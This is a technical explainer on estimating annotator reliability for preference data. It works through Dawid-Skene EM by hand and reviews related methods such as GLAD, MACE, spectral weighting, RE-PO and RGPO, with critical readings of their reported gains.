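The E-step works out how probable each answer is, given the current matrices. For item n and answer k, the model multiplies the class frequency by one entry from each annotator's matrix:

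qₙ(k) = d(k) × ∏ₘ Aₘ(yₙₘ, k) / Σₗ [d(l) × ∏ₘ Aₘ(yₙₘ, l)]

Here yₙₘ is the label annotator m gave to item n, and the products run over the annotators who judged that item. The denominator makes the probabilities of all possible answers add up to 1. Conditional independence allows the multiplication.

The M-step re-estimates the matrices and frequencies by counting, with each item split between its possible answers in proportion to q:

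Aₘ(j, k) = (sum of qₙ(k) over the items that m labelled j) / (sum of qₙ(k) over all the items that m judged)

d(k) = average of qₙ(k) over all items

The two steps repeat until the numbers stop changing. The consensus answer for each item is then the one with the highest q. A developer can also keep q as a soft label that reflects which annotators chose each answer as well as how many did.

### A run by hand

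Suppose that Ana, Ben and Cleo judge 20 pairs, and that this time their accuracies are unknown. They all agree on ten pairs. Cleo is outvoted on four, Ben on four and Ana on two. In each of these groups, the majority favours the first response on half the pairs and the second on the other half. This keeps both class frequencies at 0.5, and a single number, the chance of a right answer, describes each person's matrix.

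The starting guess is the share of votes, so each answer with a 2–1 majority has probability 2/3. In the first M-step, Ana's expected number of right answers is 10 + 8 × 2/3 + 2 × 1/3 = 16 out of 20, an accuracy of 0.80. For Ben and for Cleo it is 10 + 6 × 2/3 + 4 × 1/3 = 15.3, or 0.77. The E-step then returns to the two pairs on which Ana stood alone. The odds that she was right are (0.80 / 0.20) / (0.767 / 0.233)² = 0.37, which is a probability of 0.27. Further rounds go the same way:

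| Round | Ana's accuracy | Ben's and Cleo's accuracy | Probability that Ana is right when she stands alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.38 |
| 7 | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.51 |
| Final | 0.95 | 0.72 | 0.72 |

Ana agrees with Ben and with Cleo more often than they agree with each other, so her estimated accuracy rises and theirs falls. In the seventh round, her answer becomes the more probable one on both pairs where she disagreed with both of them. Stopping after five rounds would have kept the majority's answer. Dawid and Skene describe EM as "slow but sure". In this small case, the agreement rates give the same result in one step. Ana agrees with each of the others on 14 of the 20 pairs and they agree with each other on 12, so a₁² = 0.4 × 0.4 / 0.2 = 0.8 and her accuracy is 0.95.

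That estimate depends on very few votes. If Ana had voted the other way on two of the unanimous pairs, one in each direction, each of the three annotators would have disagreed with the other two four times. Their records would then be equivalent, so all three would have an estimated accuracy of 0.72.

EM's result also depends on its starting point. Each round makes the observed votes at least as probable as before, but Ibrahim and colleagues note that EM is guaranteed to reach only a local optimum, a solution that small changes can't improve although a better one may exist elsewhere. Zeros in an annotator's matrix can keep EM from finding a better solution. Suppose a researcher starts by treating every majority label as certain, and one annotator was in the majority on all of her pairs. Her matrix then contains no errors, so the E-step gives zero probability to any answer she didn't choose,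 and the next M-step again finds no errors. Her vote therefore decides every pair she judged, however many people disagree. Starting from vote shares or adding a few imaginary errors to each matrix makes this less likely. Researchers can also run EM from several starting points and keep the solution under which the votes are most probable.

### Difficult items and careless annotators

Under the Dawid-Skene model, an annotator is as likely to make a mistake on a close comparison as on an obvious one. *Whose Vote Should Count More* (Whitehill, Ruvolo and colleagues, 2009) drops this assumption in a model called GLAD. Each annotator has an ability α and each item has an ease β, and the chance of a right answer is σ(α × β), where σ is the same logistic function as in the Bradley-Terry model. An annotator with α = 2 is right 88% of the time on an item with β = 1, but only 62% of the time when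 β = 0.25. If annotators disagree about an item, GLAD can lower its estimated ease, so that the disagreement reduces the dissenters' estimated abilities by less.

This seems well suited to preference data, which contains many close comparisons, but it requires estimating an extra number for every item. On MultiPref, that would be 10,461 values of β, each estimated mainly from four votes. GLAD still assumes that every item has one right answer. If annotators disagreed over a long and a short reply about necklaces, GLAD could only treat the question as hard, even though they may have found it easy and wanted different things.

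MACE, which Hovy and colleagues introduced in 2013, models annotators' carelessness. It assumes that on each item an annotator either knows the answer and gives it, with probability θ, or guesses without regard to the item. When the correct answer is k, the annotator gives it with probability θ + (1 − θ) × g(k), where g(k) is how often that annotator picks k when guessing. An annotator with θ = 0.6 who guesses evenly between two responses is right 80% of the time. If she instead picks the first response in 90% of her guesses, she is right 96% of the time when the first response is better and 64% of the time when the second is.

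When guesses are split evenly between two options, θ equals 2p − 1, which is the a in the agreement equation. Anthropologists call this quantity competence when the answers are a group's shared beliefs. Because θ can't be negative, MACE assumes that nobody does worse than guessing. This removes the ambiguity over signs, but it means the model can't describe someone who has misread the scale and systematically marks the worse response.

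GLAD estimates one number per annotator, and MACE estimates two when there are two labels. The full Dawid-Skene model estimates K(K − 1) numbers per annotator for K labels, which is 2 when annotators choose between two responses, 6 if they may also declare a tie, and 30 for the six-point scale in HelpSteer2-Preference. Thirty numbers are far too many to estimate for an annotator who has judged 75 pairs. A developer could collapse the scale to "first" and "second", or use what Ibrahim and colleagues call the one-coin model, which gives each annotator a single accuracy.

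### Reliability from an eigenvector

The agreement equation can also give the reliability of a whole group at once. Ana, Ben and Cleo's original accuracies of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6 correspond to this table, in which each entry is the product of two people's values of a:

| | Ana | Ben | Cleo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.64 | 0.48 | 0.16 |
| Ben | 0.48 | 0.36 | 0.12 |
| Cleo | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.04 |

Multiplying this matrix by the list (0.8, 0.6, 0.2) gives (0.832, 0.624, 0.208), which is the same list multiplied by 1.04. A list with this property is called an eigenvector of the matrix, and standard software finds it quickly even for hundreds of annotators. Every annotator agrees perfectly with themselves, so the votes supply only the entries off the diagonal, and a researcher has to fill in the diagonal from the other entries.

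Parisi, Strino and colleagues (2013), in *Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data*, developed this spectral method for two-way labels. They use covariances, which measure whether two people's votes vary together, instead of raw agreement. Two annotators who always choose the first response agree every time, but their votes don't vary at all and their covariance is zero. Parisi and colleagues also allow for different error rates on the two labels by using balanced accuracy, the average of an annotator's accuracy on items with each latent answer. If π is balanced accuracy and b is the difference in frequency between the two answers, the covariance of annotators i and j is:

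(2πᵢ − 1) × (2πⱼ − 1) × (1 − b²)

The last factor is the same for every pair, so it doesn't affect the ranking of annotators. The signs are still ambiguous, and Parisi and colleagues also settle them by assuming that most annotators are more accurate than chance.

The method then uses each annotator's entry in the eigenvector as the weight of their vote. These weights approximate the log-odds weights well for annotators with accuracy near 0.5 but are too low for excellent ones. The spectral weight of an annotator at 0.99 is 1.2 times that of one at 0.9, while the log-odds weight is 2.1 times as large. This is a disadvantage when the accuracy estimates are good, but it limits the damage from bad estimates, because a short run of perfect answers can't produce an enormous weight. Parisi and colleagues also recommend starting EM from the resulting labels instead of from majority vote.

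### Spectral weights on preference labels

Chhan, Novoseller and Lawhern (2024), in *Crowd-PrefRL*, applied Parisi and colleagues' method to preferences between short clips of simulated robots walking and running. Each simulated annotator preferred the clip with the higher task score, but with a random amount of noise, so that most had error rates between 15% and 40%. They generated 100 crowds each of 7, 11 and 15 annotators, and compared the spectral labels with those from majority vote.

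The spectral labels had fewer errors in about 90% of the crowds, usually by up to 4 percentage points. They beat the best individual annotator in nearly all the crowds. The advantage grew when annotators differed more in accuracy, as the theory of weighted votes predicts.

Chhan and colleagues tested whether fewer label errors produced better robots by training robots on labels from two crowds of 15. They chose one crowd because its spectral labels were about 4 points more accurate than majority vote, and the other because the two methods were about equally accurate. With the first crowd, robots trained on spectral labels scored higher on all three tasks than those trained on majority-vote labels, but with the second there was little difference. One favourable crowd is weak evidence, and the researchers averaged only the middle six of ten runs per condition, but this is the pattern one would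 expect if more accurate labels produce better robots.

Chhan and colleagues then tested whether they could use the weights to detect a minority with a different goal. Of 15 simulated annotators, 11 rewarded a hopping robot for moving forward and 4 rewarded it for jumping high. After the annotators had judged 100 pairs of clips from early in the robot's training, the two groups' weights were clearly separated, with the dividing line at about zero. They repeated this with 110 annotators in one group and 40 in the other, and a standard clustering method found two groups from the weights alone. Pooling the votes within each group gave labels with an error rate of about 1% for the minority and zero for the majority, measured against each group's own goal.

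The method could no longer distinguish the two groups when the clips came from a later stage of training. By then the robot's better attempts went both further and higher, so both groups preferred the same clips. The method can therefore detect a minority only from items on which it disagrees with the majority. A random sample of easy comparisons could hide disagreement among annotators.

If a developer computes one pooled label for everyone, a negative weight reverses an annotator's vote, so their vote for the higher jump counts as evidence against it. A weight near zero is ambiguous, since the annotator could be clicking at random or could have a goal unrelated to the majority's.

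Chhan and colleagues' experiments used only simulated annotators, each of which judged every pair. In MultiPref, most entries in the agreement table would be empty or based on two or three shared pairs.

### How many labels does an estimate need?

Even with an answer key, reliability is hard to measure from a few labels. If an annotator's true accuracy is p and she has judged n items, the standard error of her measured accuracy is √(p(1 − p)/n). For p = 0.7 and n = 20 it is 0.10. Her measured accuracy could easily be 0.6 or 0.8, and her log-odds weight would be more than three times as large at 0.8 (1.39) as at 0.6 (0.41). The standard error falls to about 0.05 with 75 labels, roughly the number each HelpSteer2 annotator supplied, and to 0.03 with 184, the average in MultiPref if 227 people shared the work. If two annotators have accuracies of 0.7 and 0.8, each must supply about 150 labels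 before the gap equals two standard errors of the difference. Without an answer key the uncertainty is larger, because the correct answers must be estimated too.

One remedy is to pull uncertain estimates towards the average. Meir and colleagues weight an annotator's own estimate by m / (m + 10), where m is the number of times they have compared her labels with someone else's, and give the remaining weight to the average of all annotators. If her own estimate is 0.9 and the average is 0.7, she gets 0.83 after 20 comparisons and 0.88 after 100. Bayesian versions of the Dawid-Skene model have a similar effect, because they start each confusion matrix from a prior that has less influence as data accumulates.

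Rough estimates of reliability can still save money. According to Meir and colleagues, most practical tasks at Meta collect at most three labels per item, which leaves little room for sophisticated weighting. They use reliability mainly to decide whether an item needs another label. On one of Meta's datasets, this method matched the accuracy of a baseline that chose the number of labels at random, with 19% fewer labels.

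### Comparisons with majority vote

*Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (Beskorovainyi, 2026) compared three ways to pool labels in a simulation. Twelve annotators judged whether 1,500 items belonged to a category. Five were experts with accuracies between 0.85 and 0.97, five were mediocre (0.58 to 0.72), and two were at or below chance (0.35 to 0.50). Each item received three, five or seven votes.

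The three methods were majority vote, the Dawid-Skene model and a simple running score that Beskorovainyi had seen in commercial use. In the running score, each annotator starts with a weight of 1, which rises by 0.1 when they agree with the weighted consensus and falls by 0.1 when they disagree, but always stays between 0 and 2.

Over 60 runs, Dawid-Skene recovered the right label six to seven percentage points more often than majority vote. The running score was no better than majority vote with three votes per item, and about two points better with seven. Its weakness is that it caps each annotator's weight at 2. An annotator who agrees with the consensus 60% of the time gains 0.02 per item on average and reaches the cap after about 50 items. One who agrees 95% of the time reaches it sooner but can go no higher. Experts and mediocre annotators both had a median final weight of 2, whereas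 log-odds weights would have given a typical expert nearly four times the influence.

Beskorovainyi attributes Dawid-Skene's success to its use of a full confusion matrix for each annotator. In the main simulation, though, annotators were equally accurate on both labels, so their error rates were symmetric. The gain probably came from weighting experts much more heavily than the others, which a single well-estimated accuracy per annotator could also have done. Full confusion matrices mattered more in a variant where annotators missed members of the category more often than they wrongly included other items. There, Dawid-Skene's lead over majority vote grew to between 8.7 and 10.8 points. Without the two annotators at or below chance, the lead shrank to between 3.0 and 3.5 points.

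Beskorovainyi also trained classifiers on the pooled labels and tested them against correct labels. The table shows F₁ scores for the better of two classifiers. An F₁ score combines missed and false matches into a number from 0 to 1. Training on correct labels instead gave a score of 0.997.

| Votes per item | Majority vote | Running score | Dawid-Skene |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.956 | 0.956 | 0.973 |
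| 5 | 0.970 | 0.971 | 0.988 |
| 7 | 0.979 | 0.986 | 0.992 |

Dawid-Skene with three votes per item did slightly better than majority vote with five, so estimating reliability helped at least as much as adding two votes per item. The weaker classifier gained less than one point regardless of the number of votes, because it had other limitations.

The simulation suits Dawid-Skene because every item has a right answer, the annotators' errors are unrelated by construction, and their accuracies vary widely. With three votes per item, each annotator also judges 375 items on average, well above the averages for MultiPref and HelpSteer2.

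*Wisdom of the AI Crowd (AI-CROWD) for Ground Truth Approximation* (2026), a protocol for pooling labels from eleven language models, uses majority vote partly because it outperformed Dawid-Skene and GLAD in earlier studies. Those studies had panels of 10 to 20 fairly accurate annotators, and the more complex models risked fitting noise. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) also pools language models' answers, including on the UltraFeedback preference dataset. Its new weighting rules, which use more than each model's vote, beat both majority vote and Dawid-Skene in most cases. These results may not carry over to human annotators, because language models often make the same mistakes, which breaks the assumption of unrelated errors. For a human panel, a developer can get a first indication of how much the choice of method matters by running both majority vote and Dawid-Skene and counting how many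 labels change. If only 3% change, as on the five-person panel above, switching from majority vote to Dawid-Skene could raise accuracy by at most three points, even if every change were correct.

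## How is reliability estimated while a reward model is being trained, and does it help?

Pooling votes before training requires several judgements per pair, which most preference datasets lack. A developer can instead estimate reliability while training the reward model. The reward model learns from everyone's labels, so it can predict how a typical annotator would judge any pair. The developer can then compare each annotator's labels with those predictions, even if nobody else judged the same pairs.

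### Two ways to put an annotator into the Bradley-Terry model

Ordinary Bradley-Terry training assumes that every annotator prefers response A to response B with the same probability, σ(r_A − r_B). Researchers let this probability differ between annotators in two main ways.

Crowd-BT, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2013, adds a chance that the annotator reports the reverse of her preference. Annotator k reports it correctly with probability qₖ:

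P(k chooses A) = qₖ × σ(r_A − r_B) + (1 − qₖ) × σ(r_B − r_A)

An annotator with q = 1 follows the ordinary model, one with q = 0.5 answers at random, and one with q = 0 always reports the reverse. According to *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), Crowd-BT needs items with known answers to choose starting values for q.

The alternative is to multiply the score difference by a number αₖ, which may be negative:

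P(k chooses A) = σ(αₖ × (r_A − r_B))

α = 1 gives the ordinary model, α = 0 gives random answers, and a negative α gives reversed ones. The model is close to GLAD, but uses the score gap in place of the item's ease. Shejole and colleagues fit it with an EM algorithm that needs no items with known answers.

The table shows how often three annotators would choose the higher-scored response.

| Score gap | Ordinary model | Reversal model, q = 0.8 | Multiplier model, α = 0.5 |
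|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| 6 | 0.998 | 0.80 | 0.95 |

The models predict similar error rates on close pairs but different ones on obvious pairs. In the reversal model, an annotator with q = 0.8 gets one obvious pair in five wrong, which describes someone who misclicks or sometimes answers without reading. In the multiplier model, mistakes become rare as the gap grows, which describes someone who reads everything but can't detect small differences. A single misclick on an obvious pair can therefore sharply lower a careful annotator's estimated α.

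In the reversal model, q also differs slightly from the accuracy discussed earlier. It measures how faithfully an annotator reports a typical preference. An annotator with q = 1 still chooses the lower-scored response 27% of the time when the gap in scores is 1, because the Bradley-Terry model allows for variation in people's preferences.

An annotator who isn't judging the content may follow an irrelevant feature, such as an item's position on the screen, rather than reverse preferences. Shejole and colleagues describe a model of this behaviour by Bugakova and colleagues (2019). It could be useful for data like HelpSteer2-Preference, where annotators chose the second response more often than the first.

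### Trust, ignore or flip

Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, apply the multiplier model to robot control. Their method, TriTrust-PBRL, uses comparisons of simulated robots' movements to learn one reward function together with each annotator's trust value, α. The annotators are simulated too, and each judges a separate set of pairs.

Each label changes an annotator's trust value, α, in proportion to the score gap and to how unexpected her choice was. Suppose the gap is 2 and her α is 0.5, so the model expects her to choose the higher-scored movement 73% of the time. If she does, α rises by 0.54 times the learning rate. If she doesn't, it falls by 1.46 times the learning rate. If she answers at random, α therefore falls by an average of 0.46 times the learning rate per label and moves towards zero, where her labels have no effect. If she keeps choosing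 the lower-scored movement, α eventually becomes negative, and the method treats her labels as evidence for the movements she rejected.

A consistently reversed annotator can be more useful than a random one. On a walking task with only 500 comparisons, the robot's final score was 533 with two reliable annotators, two random and one reversed, but 263 when a third random annotator replaced the reversed one. The advantage appeared in three of four such tests and had mostly disappeared by 3,000 labels. Annotators who reversed only some of their labels received trust values near zero or slightly above it, so the method gave their labels little weight.

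Flipping depends on knowing which direction is right, and the labels alone aren't enough to determine this. A gap of 2 with trust 0.8 gives the same probability as a gap of −2 with trust −0.8, so changing the sign of every reward and every trust value leaves all the predictions the same. Ana, Ben and Cleo's agreement rates had the same ambiguity, but here the wrong sign would train a robot to do the opposite of what the reliable annotators wanted.

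Hosseini and colleagues resolve the ambiguity by starting all reward gaps at zero and all trust values equal. The first update is then an ordinary Bradley-Terry fit in which every annotator has the same influence, so the larger group of annotators sets the direction. Later updates raise the trust of annotators who agree with that direction. The table shows how often 200 runs ended with the right direction.

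| Panel | Large random starting gaps | Gaps start at zero |
|---|---|---|
| 3 reliable, 1 random | 18% | 100% |
| 3 reliable, 1 reversed | 36% | 100% |
| 1 reliable, 3 reversed | 62.5% | 0% |

The method therefore needs reliable annotators to outnumber reversed ones. Random annotators matter much less, because their labels don't consistently favour either direction. Hosseini and colleagues also tried all 66 mixtures of reliable, random and reversed annotators in a group of ten, and the method found the right direction in about 99% of runs where reliable annotators outnumbered reversed ones. When reversed annotators were in the majority, it learned their direction and gave the reliable annotators negative trust. More labels from the same people would not have corrected this.

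When one of four annotators gave reversed preferences, a robot trained with TriTrust-PBRL succeeded about 85% of the time at sweeping an object into a hole. The success rate stayed near zero with a method that weighted all annotators equally, and was about half of TriTrust-PBRL's with a method that tried to filter out bad labels.

TriTrust-PBRL also did better than a reversal model on a walking task, with a return of about 950 against 850, and the reversal model's return later dropped to about 700. The simulated annotators were reliable, random or fully reversed, and both models can represent all of these exactly, so the result is weak evidence about which model better fits human annotators. The difference probably comes from how easily each model trains.

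### RE-PO compares labels with the model's predictions

*RE-PO* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses a reversal model to train language models directly on preferences. It cites an estimate that 20% to 40% of pairs in modern preference datasets may have corrupted or inconsistent labels. Some of those pairs may well reflect honest disagreement, which Zhang and colleagues found to be common.

RE-PO assumes that each pair has a noise-free preference, which annotator k reports correctly with probability ηₖ. This probability is the annotator's reliability and plays the same role as q in Crowd-BT. Training repeats three calculations.

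It first works out how likely each label is to be correct. If p is the probability that the model currently gives to the recorded preference, then by Bayes' rule:

w = pη / (pη + (1 − p)(1 − η))

It then trains the language model on both possible preferences, weighted by w:

loss = −[w × log p + (1 − w) × log(1 − p)]

Finally, it sets each annotator's η to the average w of her labels. Suppose an annotator with η = 0.9 has given three labels, and the model assigns them probabilities of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.2. Their values of w are 0.99, 0.95 and 0.69, so her η falls to 0.88. In practice, Cao and colleagues update η after every small batch and move it only 10% of the way towards the batch average.

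The next table shows what happens to a label from an annotator with η = 0.9. The last two columns show how strongly DPO pulls the score gap towards the recorded preference, with and without RE-PO.

| Model's probability for the label, p | Probability that it is correct, w | Pull in ordinary DPO, 1 − p | Pull with RE-PO, w − p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 0.20 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.49 |
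| 0.05 | 0.32 | 0.95 | 0.27 |
| 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.99 | 0.07 |

The labels that disagree most with the model have the most influence on training in ordinary DPO, but very little in RE-PO. Cao and colleagues write that a low w turns training towards the opposite preference, but in the DPO version this happens only if η is below 0.5. When η is above 0.5, w is always larger than p, so the label still moves the model towards the preference it records, even if only weakly. *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) derives the same threshold for a loss of this form.

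When DPO starts from its reference model, p is 0.5 for every pair, so w equals η. If everyone starts with η = 0.9, the first updates are ordinary DPO with slightly softened labels. The most common preferences shape the model, and its predictions then determine whose estimated reliability falls, so here too the majority strongly influences what counts as correct.

The Dawid-Skene model uses other annotators' labels for a pair to help estimate whether an annotator was right. When each pair has only one label, there are no others to compare it with, and RE-PO uses the prediction of the model being trained instead. If most annotators favour long responses and the model learns to do the same, RE-PO can lower its reliability estimate for someone who carefully picks the better short response and raise it for someone who picks the longer response without reading either.

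Annotators who label no pairs in common still affect each other's scores, because their labels train the same model. Hosseini and colleagues also rely on this effect in their robot experiments, but they point out that it doesn't guarantee correct estimates. Their proof that the labels determine rewards and trust, up to scale and sign, requires annotators to have labelled pairs in common.

Cao and colleagues prove that η converges to an annotator's true reliability from any starting value between 0 and 1. Their theorem assumes unlimited data, a model that doesn't assign 50% to every pair, and perfect calibration, meaning that the model's preference probabilities match the true ones. Perfect calibration is a very strong assumption, since a developer who had the true preference probabilities would already have what training is meant to produce. The theorem shows that a correct model can reveal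 who is reliable, but leaves open whether training on unreliable labels produces such a model.

RE-PO's estimates were also tested on copies of UltraFeedback, a preference dataset, with random errors added. With GPT-4o's labels treated as the truth, the estimates closely followed the real error rates of one or two artificial annotators. Random errors are easy for this kind of model to detect because they follow no pattern that the language model could learn. A habit such as always choosing the longer response would have been a harder test.

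RE-PO finds labels that look wrong. One prompt asked for the topic of a text as a single number from 1 to 14, with no other output. Both responses gave the right number, 13, but the rejected one added a short explanation, while the chosen one invented and answered a series of further questions. RE-PO estimated a probability of 0.037 that this label was correct.

### Did RE-PO produce better models?

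Cao and colleagues measured the results mainly on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of 805 instructions. A language-model judge compares each answer with one from a reference model. The benchmark reports a raw win rate and a length-controlled one, which corrects for the judge's tendency to favour long answers. The table gives length-controlled rates for DPO.

| Training data | Reliability values | Base model | DPO | DPO with RE-PO |
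|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback prompts | 1 for the whole dataset | Mistral 7B | 28.5% | 35.5% |
| UltraFeedback prompts | 1 for the whole dataset | Llama 3 8B | 40.8% | 44.1% |
| MultiPref | 1 for each of 227 annotators | Mistral 7B | 28.8% | 31.8% |
| MultiPref | 1 for each of 227 annotators | Llama 3 8B | 36.7% | 41.1% |

RE-PO achieved its largest gain, 7.0 points, without telling annotators apart. The UltraFeedback-based datasets don't record who gave each label, so the researchers treated all labels as coming from one virtual annotator with one η. RE-PO could only give less influence to labels that disagreed with the model. The same is true of the other 7.0-point gain, in the raw win rate of Llama 3 trained with IPO, a relative of DPO.

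The size of the gain also depends on the settings. With Mistral and DPO, RE-PO reached 35.5% when η started at 0.9, but only 30.9% to 31.4% when it started at 0.55, 0.75 or 0.99. Changing how fast η adapts gave results between 30.1% and 33.4%. All of these beat DPO's 28.5%, but a typical gain was closer to 3 points than 7. At the two slowest adaptation speeds, the raw win rate fell slightly below ordinary DPO's. The main experiments used the best-performing settings, so the headline figures are probably somewhat optimistic.

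Label smoothing, a simpler method that treats every recorded preference as slightly uncertain by the same amount, sometimes did better than RE-PO. It beat RE-PO on both win rates when the researchers trained Mistral with CPO, another relative of DPO, and on the length-controlled rate when they trained Llama 3 with SimPO.

MultiPref is the only dataset on which RE-PO estimated a reliability for each real person. The gains there were 3.0 and 4.4 points, and about the same with a different judge model, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp. However, Cao and colleagues compared RE-PO only with ordinary DPO, so they would also need to run it on MultiPref with one η for everyone to find out whether the individual scores helped. The single-η gains on the other datasets were 7.0 and 3.3 points, so there is no obvious sign that 227 separate values helped more than a single value would have.

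### RGPO pools the votes before training

Huang and colleagues presented Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization (RGPO) at the ICML conference in 2026. Unlike RE-PO, RGPO estimates reliability entirely from annotators' votes, and it does so before training the language model.

RGPO first reduces every judgement to one of three labels: the first response is better, the second is better, or they tie. It then runs the Dawid-Skene model to infer each pair's latent answer and each annotator's confusion matrix. An annotator's reliability score is her probability of giving the right label, averaged over the three possible latent answers. RGPO drops the pairs whose inferred answer is a tie, because DPO needs a preferred response in each pair.

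It then gives each remaining pair a weight based on how far reliable annotators agree. Each annotator who chose a side gets a share of the vote proportional to her reliability. If H is the entropy of the resulting split, which is 0 for a unanimous vote and 1 for an even one, the weight is:

weight = ½ × (tanh((1 − H) / λ) + 1)

Suppose four annotators have reliabilities of 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5, and only the least reliable, who has 19% of the weighted vote, prefers the second response. With λ = 1, the value used in the main experiments, the pair gets a weight of 0.64. If the most reliable annotator were the lone dissenter, the weight would be 0.55. A unanimous pair gets 0.88 and an evenly split one 0.50, so a contested pair still counts more than half as much as a unanimous one.

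On MultiPref, the reliability scores average 0.646, with most between 0.5 and 0.8. With three possible answers, someone who ignores the responses scores one third on average, however often she picks each label, which isn't true of ordinary accuracy. Huang and colleagues found a few annotators below 0.4 and traced most of these low scores to people who had labelled very few pairs.

RGPO classed 29.03% of MultiPref pairs as ties, up from 12.27% when every annotator had equal weight. Huang and colleagues see this as evidence that their method recognises ambiguous pairs. They may be right, but a "tie" in the Dawid-Skene model is only a class of pairs with a similar pattern of votes, so it could include pairs that sharply divided people, even if few of them called the responses equal. Annotators would then get lower reliability scores for not saying "tie" on pairs where they had a clear preference.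 Someone who is right on 85% of the pairs with a winner but says "tie" on only 20% of the inferred ties would score 0.63.

### Where RGPO helped and where it didn't

RGPO improved the result in 32 of the 36 comparisons that Huang and colleagues report, which cover two datasets, two base models, three training methods and three measures. They mark 15 of the gains as statistically significant. With Llama 3 8B and DPO on MultiPref, for example, the win rate on Arena-Hard, where a model judges responses to 500 difficult prompts, rose from 43.7% to 46.6%. The length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 35.6% to 38.3%.

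The four scores that fell all came from Qwen2.5 7B:

| Dataset and method | Measure | Without RGPO | With RGPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref, DPO | Arena-Hard | 78.20% | 77.10% |
| MultiPref, IPO | Arena-Hard | 81.30% | 80.90% |
| HelpSteer2, DPO | AlpacaEval 2, raw | 40.31% | 39.83% |
| HelpSteer2, IPO | AlpacaEval 2, raw | 40.60% | 40.04% |

These losses are small. A bigger qualification is that some of the largest gains repaired damage that training had done. Training Llama 3 on HelpSteer2 with SimPO cut its raw AlpacaEval 2 win rate from 31.61% to 12.31%, and adding RGPO brought it back to 25.60%. On Arena-Hard, the untrained model scored 36.9%, SimPO 6.1%, and SimPO with RGPO 26.1%. RGPO made the training much less harmful, but the model still scored lower on both measures than it had before training. Its length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 win rate did improve, from 30.28% before training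 to 40.32% with SimPO and RGPO.

An ablation shows which part of RGPO matters more. It uses Llama 3, DPO and MultiPref.

| Training | AlpacaEval 2, raw | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 39.51% | 35.55% | 43.7% |
| Agreement weights only | 38.97% | 35.77% | 42.5% |
| Inferred labels only | 40.13% | 37.48% | 45.4% |
| Full RGPO | 40.74% | 38.30% | 46.6% |

The agreement weights did not help by themselves, and most of the gain came from the inferred labels. Those labels also changed which pairs the model trained on. After removing ties, RGPO trained on 7,424 pairs, compared with 9,177 under equal weights. Training time per epoch fell by about 19%, matching the reduction in pairs. The gain could therefore come from correcting labels, from dropping contested pairs or from both.

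Huang and colleagues checked whether filtering explained the gain by training another model without the judgements that annotators had marked as uncertain or as a guess. This model scored 45.2% on Arena-Hard, a gain about half as large as RGPO's, although its raw AlpacaEval 2 score fell slightly. But the filter removed only 1,712 of 41,844 judgements, or 4%, whereas RGPO removed 19% of the training pairs. A fairer test would remove as many pairs as RGPO did, starting with the closest votes, and leave the other labels unchanged.

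The Arena-Hard score also depended on λ. It was 46.6% at λ = 1 and between 44.3% and 46.2% at the five other values tested. All six scores were higher than ordinary DPO's, but some by less than one percentage point.

### What do RGPO's scores measure?

RGPO's reliability scores for HelpSteer2, which range from 0.479 to 0.699, describe six positions in the list of judgements, not people. Huang and colleagues argue that the positions are still informative because their ratings show different patterns. For example, the two responses' ratings differ more at the fourth and fifth positions, and least at the sixth.

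The position scores could differ for reasons unrelated to reliability. Most pairs don't have six judgements, so the later positions cover fewer pairs. If those pairs were harder or more contested, the later positions would score differently even if the same people filled every position. The gains on HelpSteer2 don't show that the position scores are meaningful either, because RGPO again trained on many fewer pairs after its share of ties rose from 11.71% to 31.90%.

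RGPO also doesn't account for difficulty in the way Huang and colleagues claim. They write that its scores don't unfairly penalise someone who judged many ambiguous pairs, but RGPO relies on the Dawid-Skene model, which has no term for difficulty. Suppose two people are both right on 90% of easy pairs and 60% of hard ones. If one receives 80% easy pairs and the other 20%, their accuracies will be 84% and 66%, although they are equally good. The tie class may absorb some of the hardest pairs, but it can't separate close pairs from obvious ones among the rest.

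Random assignment would reduce this problem for people who label many pairs. RE-PO and the multiplier model also handle difficulty better if their score gaps are accurate. In RE-PO, a label on a pair with p = 0.5 has a w equal to the annotator's current η, so it doesn't change her estimated reliability. In the multiplier model, a pair with no score gap has no effect on trust.

The evaluations have a different weakness, which is that AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard both use language models as judges. A higher win rate shows that a judge model chose the answers more often, not that MultiPref's annotators, or the people they were meant to represent, would agree. Zhang and colleagues found that model judges fail to account for disagreement between people, and that divisive features such as response style strongly influence their verdicts. Repeating the evaluation with a second judge model, as Cao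 and colleagues did, guards against the quirks of one judge but not against preferences that the judges share. A better test would hold back some annotators' votes and check how well the trained model predicts them.

### Reliability that depends on the question

A single reliability score for each annotator can be misleading even if it is a correct average. Suppose an annotator is right 95% of the time about recipes and 55% of the time about tax law. If she judges equal numbers of each, her average reliability is 75%. A developer who uses that figure will give her judgements too little weight on recipes and too much on tax law.

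Reliability-aware preference learning estimates how far to trust each judgement. *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback* (2024) adjusts the Bradley-Terry model for how well an annotator's feedback is expected to match her true preferences, given what she knows and can judge. If she can't check a factual claim, she may choose the longer answer or the one that agrees with her, although she would rather have the accurate one. In a setting where such mistakes were likely, the adjusted models gave more value to factual accuracy than models trained with existing methods. A 2025 paper by Singhal, Laidlaw and Dragan, which Hosseini and colleagues discuss, also estimates the reliability of individual judgements and uses the estimates to weight reward-model training.

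Comparing annotators with each other misses mistakes they all make. If all five people on a panel lack the knowledge to check a claim and choose the same wrong answer, Dawid-Skene raises its estimate of everyone's reliability. A method that expects poor judgement on such questions can discount the unanimous vote, but it needs a good estimate of what annotators can judge, which it can't get from their agreement alone.

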